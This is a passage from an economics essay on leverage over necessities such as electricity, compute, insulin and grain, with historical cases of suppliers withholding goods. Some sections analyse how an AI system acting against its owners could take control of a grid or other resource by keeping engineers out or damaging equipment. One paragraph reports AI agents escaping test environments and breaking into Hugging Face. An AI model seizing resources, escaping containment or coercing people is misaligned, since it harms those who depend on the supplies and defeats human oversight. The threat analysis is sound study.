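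A price fixed in a long contract can be right today and badly wrong in five years. If the operator's costs rise from 20 to 50, it loses 15 a month at a price of 35 and has reason to neglect the lines or try to get out of the contract. A price that follows costs avoids this, but then the operator has little reason to keep costs down. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* describes how coal companies deal with the problem through price formulas and clauses that reopen negotiations at regular intervals. Another of Joskow's studies, *Price control in long term contracts* (1987), found that prices on average adjusted to major changes in the cost of supplying coal, though some contracts tracked market values very poorly. Long contracts can also be expensive for the buyer. Jha estimated that American power plants would save $2.9 billion a year by buying all their coal at current market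 prices.

Enforcing a contract also takes time. Klein and his co-authors describe how Westinghouse cancelled contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s. Nearly three years later, the courts had still not decided the cases, and customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts entitled them to. A town with two days of battery power could win its lawsuit but still have to pay whatever the operator asked while the case was pending.

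An operator's concern for its reputation can sometimes prevent a price increase that a court cannot. Suppose the town needs 12 months to replace the operator, and would then leave for good. By raising the price from 35 to 60, the operator gains 25 a month for a year, or 300, and then loses the 15 a month it would have earned at the original price. Ignoring interest, the operator would do better to keep the price at 35 if it expected to keep the town for more than 20 months after that year. If replacement took five years, the gain would be 1,500, and the operator would have to expect more than 100 further months of business. Reputation therefore protects the town less the longer it would take to replace the operator.

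Keeping the generators shortens replacement time to almost nothing, but it pays only if their upkeep costs less than 5 a month. Above that, the town would do better to stay off the grid. The generators might never run, so an engineer would consider the money wasted. Klein and his co-authors expected this kind of waste, with buyers paying for standby facilities and larger stocks that they would not otherwise want. A second operator protects the town better if the town can connect to it cheaply. But if the second connection also costs 20 a month, the town could end up with only the 30 that its old generators gave it.

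The monthly penalty is a form of *hostage*, something valuable that one side loses if it breaks the agreement. The town has already given the operator a hostage, because its lines are worthless without the operator's power, and the penalty gives the town one in return. The operator has to set money aside as security, and the town may be tempted to blame it for an outage caused by a storm in order to collect. An independent party can hold the money and judge such claims for a fee. The penalty deters only an operator that cares about losing money. If the operator stops supply anyway, the town receives 25 in place of electricity worth 100.

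Ownership also puts the town in a strong position, but as Grossman and Hart warned, it can weaken the operator's incentive to invest. Suppose the operator could improve the plant at a cost of 8 a month and make the power worth 20 a month more. If the operator owns the plant, it gets half of the 20, which exceeds its cost, so it goes ahead. If the town owns the plant, it could dismiss the operator and keep the improvement, so the operator has nothing to gain from making it and a net benefit of 12 a month is lost.

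Owning the plant is also worth very little to the town if only one company's AI system can run it, because the town's fallback is then 0 again and the price goes back to 60. Hart and Moore show that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner, because otherwise everyone who depends on them has to bargain with more people. If one company owned the plant and another owned the AI, and neither had a substitute, an equal three-way split of the 80 would give the town less than 27, or about 7 after its loan repayment.

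### Losing the skill to go back

The town can lose its fallback even if it keeps its generators. Suppose the engineers who ran them retire, and their successors have only ever watched the AI system do the work. Without people who can run the generators, the town no longer has a fallback of 30.

Hart and Moore's example of the chef helps explain why nobody maintains the skill. An engineer who spends a year learning to run the town's supply by hand will benefit only if someone later pays for that skill, and in an ordinary month nobody needs it. Hart and Moore also argue that people who work with an asset tend to act partly in the interest of whoever controls it, because they will have to bargain with them later. An engineer who wants a career will therefore learn the operator's system.

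A town can also lose skills without anyone deciding to give them up. Scrapping the generators requires a council vote, where someone may ask what power will cost in five years. But the last person who can restart them by hand can retire without a vote, and the council may believe its fallback is still 30 until it needs the generators. If the operator has a more accurate estimate, it will ask for a price that only a town without generators would accept.

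Practice can preserve the skill, but it costs money. If the town pays 45 a month for grid power, and only for the days it uses it, each day on the generators costs about 0.8 extra. Two practice days a month would take a third of the 5 it can afford to spend on upkeep. They would also show whether the generators still work.

Customers of AI companies face a related cost when they switch systems. If a rival system could run the plant just as well, but switching would cost the town the equivalent of 10 a month in retraining and new procedures, the present supplier could charge up to 10 more than its rival before the town left. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) looks at companies that build their products on AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together held almost 90 percent of the business market at the end of 2025. It concludes that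 switching costs make customers reluctant to leave a supplier, but that they will leave if the gain is large enough or the supplier cuts them off. In March 2026 customers could still choose between several equally capable models, and startups in particular were using cheap open models from China.

So these customers had a good fallback, and a supplier could extract no more than roughly the cost of switching. That protection depends on rivals staying in business and being willing to sell, and on the customer's own staff knowing the work well enough to tell whether a replacement system is doing it properly.

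### When the neighbours join too

A town's fallback often depends on what other towns do. Imagine ten towns with generators that share one repair workshop. The workshop costs 50 a month to run, so each town pays 5 and gets 30 from its generators after that payment.

The first town to join the grid gives up 30 and, with a contract it can enforce, gets 45. The other nine then pay slightly more for the workshop. When only two towns are left, each pays 25 and gets 10 from its generators. If the gains from joining are split equally, the next town to join gets 35. The last town would then have to pay the full 50 for the workshop, which is more than its generators are worth, so the workshop closes and the town joins the grid and gets 30.

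Every town had good reason to join when it did, and none is worse off than at the beginning as long as the contracts hold. But the workshop's closure also hurts any town that joined the grid and kept its generators as protection. Without repairs, its fallback drops from 30 to 0, and its price at the next renegotiation rises from 45 to 60. Skills can disappear in a similar way if a college drops its course for generator engineers because too few towns are hiring.

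The ten towns could keep the workshop open with a levy of 5 each, much less than the 15 a month that working generators take off the price. But each town would prefer the other nine to pay, since the workshop would then stay open without its contribution. The towns would need a binding agreement, or a government that could impose the levy, before the workshop closed.

The operator's incentives change as the last towns join. While it is still looking for customers, a sudden price rise in one town would frighten off the others. Klein and his co-authors discuss the same problem in franchise chains. A chain that treats one franchisee badly will find it harder to sell new franchises, but they ask what restrains a chain that has stopped growing. Part of their answer is that exploiting franchisees would lower the brand's resale value, and they knew of no chain that had done so systematically. An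 operator that never intends to sell the business would have less to lose. If it raised the price to 60 in all ten towns, each would keep 20, and none would have generators to go back to.

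## Could AI come to control energy, compute, medicine or food?

An operator that raises the price of electricity in ten towns can keep it high only until the towns find another supply or take over the plant. Its leverage depends on four conditions: it can cut off the customers it chooses, they have no good substitute, their reserves would run out before another supply arrived, and nobody can seize the resource. If any of these conditions fails, the operator has little leverage, even with a large market share.

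Stocks often last longer than they first appear to. Suppose a town has stored enough power for S days of normal use. In an emergency it can get by on a fraction e of normal use, and it can still get a fraction s from elsewhere. Its reserve time is then

S / (e − s).

The town's batteries last two days at normal use. If the town powers only the water pumps, the hospital and a few other essentials, which take a tenth of its usual supply, the batteries last 20 days. A small generator that covers half of that tenth extends this to 40 days, and one that covers all of it lets the town hold out for as long as it has fuel. Life would be miserable with 90 percent of the power gone, but the operator could no longer threaten anyone's survival.

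### Compute

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. People can live without it, so it is a necessity only where hospitals, banks or power stations can no longer work without AI.

A few companies dominate most of the steps in producing computing power for AI. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) reports that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the circuits of the latest chips. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the contracts to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia supplies over 80 percent of the graphics processors used for AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have more than 60 percent of the cloud market, in which customers rent computing over the internet. The OECD did not test whether buyers could switch to products outside these categories, so the shares may overstate how dependent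 buyers are on these companies.

Nvidia needs TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC needs ASML's machines, so none of these companies can supply compute alone. Any of them could hold up the others, but it would lose sales too.

How soon a refusal does harm depends on where in the supply chain it happens. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip plants could keep using the ones they have until those needed parts or servicing. If TSMC stopped making chips, data centres could run their installed chips for years, although they would fall behind. If a cloud company closes an account, the customer loses its computing at once, but can replace it sooner by moving to another cloud that has spare capacity. The OECD notes that data centres can take years to build and connect, and chip plants even longer.

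Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has the largest share, with about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia than the other four.

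OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the strongest AI models, are in a weaker position because they depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies for compute, as Epoch AI points out. Much of the world's AI compute now goes to other users, but Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, a hospital that urgently needed a new supplier would find less spare capacity to rent.

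Renting also leaves a company exposed to its competitors. Reflection, a startup that develops open AI models, has agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month to rent chips through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceXAI also develops models. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, which is too little time to build a data centre. If SpaceXAI ended the deal, Reflection would therefore have to rent elsewhere, and its ability to do so would depend on how many other owners had chips to spare.

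Competition lawyers worry most about companies that operate at several levels of the AI supply chain. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive market as one in which every level has several rivals and no company operates at more than one. Google, by contrast, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models. A customer that loses access to Google's models might switch to a developer that rents its computing from Google, and so still depend on Google.

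### When AI companies cut off their customers

AI companies have already refused to supply some customers, usually ones linked to a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off access to most of its Claude models for Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf had less than five days' notice (Blumberg, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*, 2025), and its chief executive said it had been ready to pay for everything it used. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

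Windsurf quickly found other suppliers of the older Claude models, but *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf still had no access to the new Claude 4 models. The newest models were therefore the hardest to replace. According to Brookings, Anthropic was promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same customers at the time. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch, and blocked xAI the following January.

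Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. Brookings reads this as covering applications as well as AI models, so a software company could break the rule without changing anything if Anthropic entered its market. The OpenAI and Google terms that Brookings quotes are narrower and forbid customers to develop competing models.

Cursor, another coding tool, had more warning. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now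 part of SpaceX, used OpenAI's models to help train its own. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason, saying that as AI becomes more capable, the company has "a new level of accountability" for how customers use its models. It refused to give Cursor its forthcoming model, Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), OpenAI had recently slowed Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns, after its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

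There is a good safety reason to restrict access to a model that can break into other people's computers. This reason is strongest for the most capable models, which also have the fewest substitutes. A company could therefore have good safety and commercial reasons to refuse the same customer. One way to tell which matters more is to check whether it supplies customers who pose a similar risk but do not compete with it.

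The refusal would have done Cursor little harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", but he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 percent. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor.

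OpenAI then let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that would give Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to Astra after all. The agreement includes stronger protections over the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that it was worried about misuse, but also with a threat made to win better terms. Neither company disclosed the price, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI gained from the threat.

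Customers can also lose a model when its developer retires it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and several other models would stop working on 11 December 2026, along with any versions customers had adapted for their own use, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text, though another of its models is cheaper than GPT-5 mini was. Six months may be plenty for a company with a chatbot, but a hospital would have to test a new model on its own cases before relying on it.

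These disputes were over business software, and nobody's life was at stake. They make it quite believable that an AI company would refuse a customer for commercial reasons, but they are poor evidence of what it would do if refusing might kill people.

### Energy

AI affects the supply of electricity as an operator and as a buyer that competes with households and factories. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes. That is about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, but the share can be much larger locally. Data centres of all kinds use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

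A large buyer can raise the price a town pays for energy, but it cannot cut the town off unless it also controls the supplier or has bought the output in advance. The OECD reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long contracts with them, and technology companies are investing in gas generators and in restarting nuclear plants. These deals are meant to power the companies' own data centres, so they give the companies little control over anyone else's supply. A deal that took up most of a region's spare capacity would matter more, because a town that wanted to leave its operator would have no alternative.

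An AI operating an electricity grid would decide who gets power. Grids already depend heavily on automatic controls, which adjust the output of power stations every few seconds, and on protective switches, which disconnect a faulty line faster than a person could react. But engineers choose the settings for these devices, and people in control rooms still make most of the larger decisions, as Duke Energy's engineers do on new connections. People also have to repair cables, maintain power stations and deliver fuel to many of them.

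If an electricity supply is withheld but the equipment is undamaged, people may be able to restore it by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations, operated the switches manually and restored power within hours. A company that had got rid of its crews or manual switches would have taken longer. Withholding electricity could still put pressure on people quickly, because most large grid batteries run for only a few hours at full output and a hospital's generators typically have fuel for a few days. Damaged equipment could prolong an outage, since a new large transformer can take two to four years to arrive.

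An AI system that took over a grid against its owners' wishes would have to keep engineers out or damage the equipment, which would be force or sabotage rather than a refusal to deal. A legal owner could normally rely on the police to remove the engineers, but it would keep control only as long as the government tolerated it. If the controller is a state, the people it cuts off may have no higher authority to turn to.

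Fuel is easier to store. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so a supplier that stopped selling to them would have to wait months for the full effect.

### Medicine

AI can help discover drugs, and a company with much better models might one day find most of the new ones. However, refusing to sell a new drug usually leaves patients no worse off than they were before it existed. A new epidemic is an exception, because patients' prospects worsen while they wait.

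A patent lets its owner stop others from making a drug for up to 20 years from the date of application. Governments can sometimes override this legal right, and American and British courts have ruled that an AI system cannot be named as the inventor on a patent. Most of the drugs people take are old enough that patents no longer keep competitors out, and generic versions account for about nine in ten American prescriptions.

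An AI would have a stronger hold over medicine if it controlled manufacturing. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi make about 90 percent of the world's insulin. People with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin. A new producer would need several years to build a sterile factory, show that its product works and get regulators' approval.

Rationing insulin would hardly help, because patients cannot safely live on half their dose. This means e is close to 1 in the formula for reserve time, which makes stocks and other suppliers more important. If three companies each supplied a third of a country's insulin and one stopped, the other two would still cover two thirds of the need without increasing production, so a 60-day stock would last 180 days. Unopened insulin keeps for about two years in a refrigerator, so a health service willing to pay could store far more than 60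 days' supply.

Three wholesalers handle over 90 percent of drug distribution in the United States. If an AI system managed their orders and stopped processing them, pharmacies could run short within days, but people could still go into the warehouses and get the drugs. An AI that ran an insulin factory would be harder to replace, especially if the staff no longer knew how to run it themselves.

### Food

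Food production is much more spread out. The world has over 600 million farms, though the largest 1 percent of them work about 70 percent of the farmland. If AIs tried to buy up land until people could no longer feed themselves, as in loic 2's example, they would need a vast number of owners to sell. Governments would also have years to notice and stop the purchases.

The supply of seed and fertiliser is more concentrated. Four companies sell about half of the world's commercial seed. Farmers can save seed from many wheat and rice varieties, but hybrid maize does not breed true, so its growers have to buy new seed every year. Canada, Russia and Belarus mine around two thirds of the world's potash, an important fertiliser. A refusal to sell seed or fertiliser would not reduce food supplies until the next harvest, so buyers would have some months to respond, but opening a new potash mine takes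 much longer.

Software gives manufacturers more immediate control over farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines reached Chechnya, but nobody there could use them because they had been locked remotely. A manufacturer, or an AI system with its access codes, could use the same feature to stop farmers' machines in the middle of a harvest. A skilled mechanic may be able to bypass the lock, but probably not on thousands of machines in the two weeks when the crop is ripe.

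Shops and warehouses would run out soonest, since many supermarkets hold only a few days of fresh food. If the ordering software failed or refused to work, staff could still load lorries and drivers make deliveries, but much less food would reach the right place.

Grain stocks are a much larger reserve, typically enough for about 110 days of normal use worldwide. People eat a little under half of the grain used, and most of the rest feeds animals or makes fuel. If governments reserved all the stored grain for people, it would last about eight months without another harvest. But the stocks are very unevenly spread. China holds about half of the world's stored wheat, while a poor importing country may have only a few weeks' supply and no way to make the Chinese government share.

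### Comparing the four

The table compares the links in each supply chain where a refusal could do the most harm.

| Resource | Who supplies it | Reserve time | Replacement time | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three companies have over 60 percent | None, unless the customer has its own machines | Days or weeks if another cloud has room; years for a new data centre | Building and repairing data centres |
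| Advanced AI chips | TSMC makes about 90 percent | Years, using installed chips | Years for a new chip plant | Running plants and supplying parts |
| Electricity | Often one local network | Hours; a few days for many hospitals | Hours by hand if nothing is broken; two to four years for a large transformer | Repairs, fuel and manual switching |
| Insulin | Three companies make about 90 percent | Weeks or months, depending on stocks | Several years for a new producer | Making, approving and dispensing it |
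| Grain | Hundreds of millions of farms | About 110 days worldwide; up to eight months with strict rationing | One growing season, if inputs are available | Farming, transport and selling land |

A sudden loss of electricity is the most dangerous, but people can also take back a working grid quickly if they still have the skills. Losing the insulin supply takes longer to cause harm, but restoring it also takes much longer. For an AI system acting against its owners, the hardest condition to meet is preventing people from seizing the resource, because all these industries still need people to do physical work on their sites. Better robots would weaken that protection. A company that owns the site can already count on the law to protect it from seizure, so its main obstacle is usually competition.

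### Do rivals and open models prevent control?

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but each extra use of it costs little. If training costs F, each use costs c, and customers use the model n times, the average cost per use is F/n + c. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost and can undercut the others. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

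So far, several companies supply the leading AI models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited by Brookings. OpenAI had led the market before Anthropic overtook it, so being first did not secure its position. But Brookings warns that all three could refuse the same customer, since each is moving into the business software that its customers sell.

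Open-weight models offer a way out of that. Their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running the model, whatever its developer later decides. In October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Brookings judged the Chinese model GLM-5 to be similar to American models at coding and much cheaper.

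For necessities, whether an open model can do the job matters more than how far it lags behind the newest model. If last year's models could already run a town's power plant, the town could use an open model that is a few months behind, and that model would still be good enough when a better one came out. The same lag would matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against an attacker with the newest model.

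Open models still need chips, however. Reflection's models may be free for anyone to copy, but Reflection trains them on a competitor's computers. A town with a copy of the weights can't use them without a machine to run them on.

Governments can also restrict the use of open models. Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It later told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees' report proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems, but acknowledged that no American open model matched them on price and performance. If American companies gave up Chinese models before a good alternative appeared, they would depend more on the three suppliers that Brookings worries about.

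Open models are most useful as protection when a customer has tested one before needing it. The town described earlier owns its power plant but relies on one company's AI to run it. Its fallback is 0 and it pays 60 a month. If an open model on the town's own computers could run the plant as well as the less skilled crew in the earlier example, the fallback would rise to 60 and the price would fall to 30. Without ever switching to the open model, the town would save 30 a month, minus the cost of the computers and of engineers who know how to use the model.

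## What have suppliers done when they could withhold a necessity?

Suppliers that could withhold a necessity have rarely stopped selling it altogether. More often they have sold a little less, or sold only on new terms, and won a higher price or a political concession. Their gains depended largely on how quickly customers found alternatives.

### California's electricity, 2000 to 2001

In the late 1990s, California opened its electricity industry to competition, hoping for cheaper power. The big utilities sold most of their fossil-fuel power stations, mainly to five companies, and then bought electricity in daily auctions that paid every seller the same price. Each of the five companies owned less than a tenth of the state's generating capacity, so the market looked competitive.

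A supplier with a small share of the market can still have the power of a monopolist. Suppose the state needs 40,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon and has 42,000 available. A company with 3,000 megawatts owns about 7 percent of the total, but without it the state is 1,000 short, so the company has that power for that hour. On a mild night, when the state needs only 25,000, the company has no such power.

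The company can raise its profit by shutting down some of its plants, without refusing to sell. Suppose it can produce 3,000 megawatts at a cost of $40 a megawatt-hour, and the price is $50 when all its plants are running. It makes $30,000 an hour. If it shuts down 500 megawatts and the price jumps to $150, it makes $275,000 an hour from the plants still running.

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, explain why electricity markets are so vulnerable to suppliers withholding output. Electricity is extremely expensive to store, and plants cannot produce beyond their capacity. Most Californian households paid fixed rates, so they had no reason to use less when the auction price soared, and the utilities had to buy whatever their customers used.

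California's spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in summer 1999 to $8.98 billion in summer 2000. Borenstein and two other economists estimated each plant's production costs, then calculated what prices would have been if every company had sold power whenever the price exceeded its cost. Higher production costs accounted for 21 percent of the increase. Another 20 percent was extra profit that cheaper plants would have made even in a competitive market, because the most expensive plants set the price paid to all of them. The remaining 59 percent, about $4.1 billion, came from market power. The economists also report in the published abstract that prices were near competitive levels in the quieter months of the first two years, which is consistent with sellers having market power only when supplies were tight.

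The generating companies blamed high prices on expensive gas, pollution permits and a shortage of power stations. These factors did matter, since Borenstein and colleagues found that spending would have tripled between the summers of 1998 and 2000 even with perfect competition. They acknowledge that their estimate of market power includes some effects of bad judgment and confusion, though they chose assumptions likely to make it too low. The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan objected that such calculations cannot reliably separate deliberate withholding from the ordinary limits on running a power station.

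Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, blame the market's design for price differences between the state's two main markets. They point to rapidly changing rules and to one buyer's attempt to hold prices down. Why prices were so high in both markets is a separate question. A recording from January 2001 provides direct evidence of withholding. In it, an Enron trader asks a power plant to get "creative" and find a reason to shut down.

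California suffered rolling blackouts that winter and spring, and its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt in April. The state took over buying power and signed long contracts worth about $40 billion, many at prices that soon looked far too high. It was still paying for the contracts years later. In June federal regulators capped wholesale prices across the western states. Californians were also using less electricity by then, and new power stations were opening, so the cap probably explains only part of the fall in prices that summer.

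### Daraprim, 2015

Daraprim is a pill for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection mainly dangerous to people with weak immune systems. Some patients with the infection in their brain could die within 12 to 24 hours, according to FDLI's *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022), and regulators had approved no drug for it with a different active ingredient. In 2015 Martin Shkreli's company Vyera, then called Turing, bought the American rights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, says the company immediately raised the list price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. Most buyers paid less than that, but FDLI puts the average price after discounts at between $228 and $305 from 2016 to 2019, still at least 13 times the old list price.

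The drug had been on sale since the 1950s and had no patent protection, so Vyera needed another way to keep competitors out. Generic manufacturers must test their copies against samples of the original, and Vyera's contracts stopped distributors from selling to them. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Imposes Penalties on Former CEO and Large Shareholder* describes how Vyera limited the number of bottles a customer could buy at once, bought back stock from wholesalers and checked distributors' sales reports for diverted tablets. The FTC said in its complaint that several generic companies had tried for more than a year to buy enough samples and failed.

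Vyera also signed an exclusive agreement with Fukuzyu, the only company approved to make the active ingredient for the American market. The FTC alleged that two large distributors agreed not to release their Daraprim sales figures, which made it harder for potential competitors to judge whether the market was worth entering.

Within months, Imprimis, a company that prepares medicines to order, gave some patients another option by offering capsules with Daraprim's active ingredient for about $1 each. But regulators had not approved the capsules, and hospitals could not simply stock them in place of Daraprim. The first approved generic arrived in February 2020, about four and a half years after the price rise.

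In January 2022 a federal court ruled that Shkreli had organised an illegal scheme to protect the monopoly. It banned him from the drug industry for life and ordered him to give up $64.6 million, and the FTC also won on appeal. According to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2022), the court found that the scheme had delayed generic competition by at least 18 months. So even if Vyera had sold samples to everyone, patients would have gone up to three years without an approved generic.

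Fortune's *'Pharma Bro' drugmaker will pay up to $40 million to settle case* (2021) reports that Vyera had already agreed to pay up to $40 million in a settlement. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the settlement also required Vyera to sell Daraprim at list price to any company developing a generic version, and to keep selling the drug until a generic reached the market.

### Russian gas, 2009 and 2022

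Russia's state-controlled gas company, Gazprom, and Ukraine were close to a bilateral monopoly in 2009. Ukraine got most of its imported gas from Gazprom, and about 80 percent of Gazprom's exports to Europe crossed Ukraine. They disagreed about debts and the price for the new year. Gazprom wanted $250 per thousand cubic metres, Ukraine offered about $200, and on 1 January Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine.

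On 7 January the flow of gas through Ukraine to the rest of Europe stopped too. Gazprom accused Ukraine of taking gas meant for other customers, and Ukraine accused Gazprom of closing the pipelines. Bulgaria had almost no other source of gas, so homes lost heating and schools closed. Ukraine was better prepared. It had a lot of gas in storage and reversed the flow in its pipelines to carry it to its eastern cities.

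The gas returned on 20 January, after the two governments agreed on a ten-year contract with prices tied to oil. Ukraine paid $360 in the first three months, much more than the price it had rejected, but only about $200 by the autumn because oil had become cheaper. Gazprom lost over $1 billion in sales during the dispute. European countries then equipped more of their pipelines to carry gas in both directions, and by the end of 2015 Ukraine was buying all its imported gas from Europe.

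In 2022 Russia withheld gas from European customers in a conflict over much more than price. After invading Ukraine, it demanded payment in roubles, and it cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April when they refused. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity, blaming a missing turbine. It reduced the flow to 20 percent in July and stopped it at the end of August.

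Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports, and Germans argued about what losing them would do. In March a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that stopping all Russian energy imports would lower national income by 0.5 to 3 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and a study by the economist Tom Krebs for a trade-union foundation estimated that the loss could reach 12 percent.

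The German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 percent in 2023. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown with Russian gas, so the exact cost is unknown, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the gloomier forecasts. In the winter of 2022–23, industry used about a quarter less gas than usual and households about a sixth less. Some factories burned oil instead, and chemical companies imported ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make. Norway and other suppliers sent more gas, and in December 2022 Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas, less than ten months after deciding to build one. The winter was also mild.

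Germans still paid heavily. In August the European gas price passed €300 a megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level over the previous decade. The government set aside up to €200 billion to help with energy bills and nationalised Uniper, the country's largest gas importer. Output in the industries that use the most energy fell by about a fifth. Bachmann's group was right that the economy could adapt, but factory closures were part of how it adapted.

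Gazprom made a record profit in the first half of 2022 while selling less gas, because prices were high. By 2023 its pipeline sales to the European Union had fallen by roughly four-fifths, and it reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years. European governments did not drop their support for Ukraine. Russia used up its leverage within about a year, although it continued to sell liquefied gas to Europe.

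### Chinese rare earths, 2010 and 2025 to 2026

Rare earths are 17 metals used in small amounts in products such as electric motors, lasers and missiles. They are a necessity for many factories, though not for human survival. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply and had just cut its annual export limit by about 40 percent. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with two of its coast guard ships near disputed islands. Japanese importers soon reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths had stopped.

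Japan released the captain within days, but it isn't clear that the reported embargo was the reason. China denied there was one, and later studies of Japanese customs records found no uniform fall in imports. China was also applying other pressure, including arresting four Japanese citizens. Shipments returned to normal after about two months.

Prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011. In response, manufacturers redesigned magnets to use less of the scarcest metals, smugglers took ore out of China, and Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas. By the middle of the decade, Japan's dependence on China had fallen from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. China ended its export limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. But falling prices ruined some of the new suppliers, including Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine and went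 bankrupt in 2015.

In 2025 other countries still depended on China, which refined about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and made a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them. Its magnet exports in May were about 74 percent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. America's annual imports of rare-earth metals and compounds cost only about $170 million, far less than the value of the cars and weapons that depended on them.

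In June the United States agreed to lift recent restrictions on selling China chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, and China agreed to approve more licences. In October China announced much wider controls, covering five more metals. It also claimed the right to license foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, while the United States halved one tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

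The truce left the April licensing system in place, so China could still slow exports of certain metals or shipments to certain customers. In January 2026, during a dispute about Taiwan, it banned exports to Japan of goods that could help the Japanese military, including some rare earths.

The United States has tried to avoid another Molycorp. In July 2025 its defence department bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price of nearly twice the market rate for ten years. In early 2026 Trump announced a mineral stockpile worth about $12 billion. But mines can produce ore sooner than new companies can learn to refine it, and almost nobody outside China refines the metals that are hardest to replace.

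### AI models running vending machines

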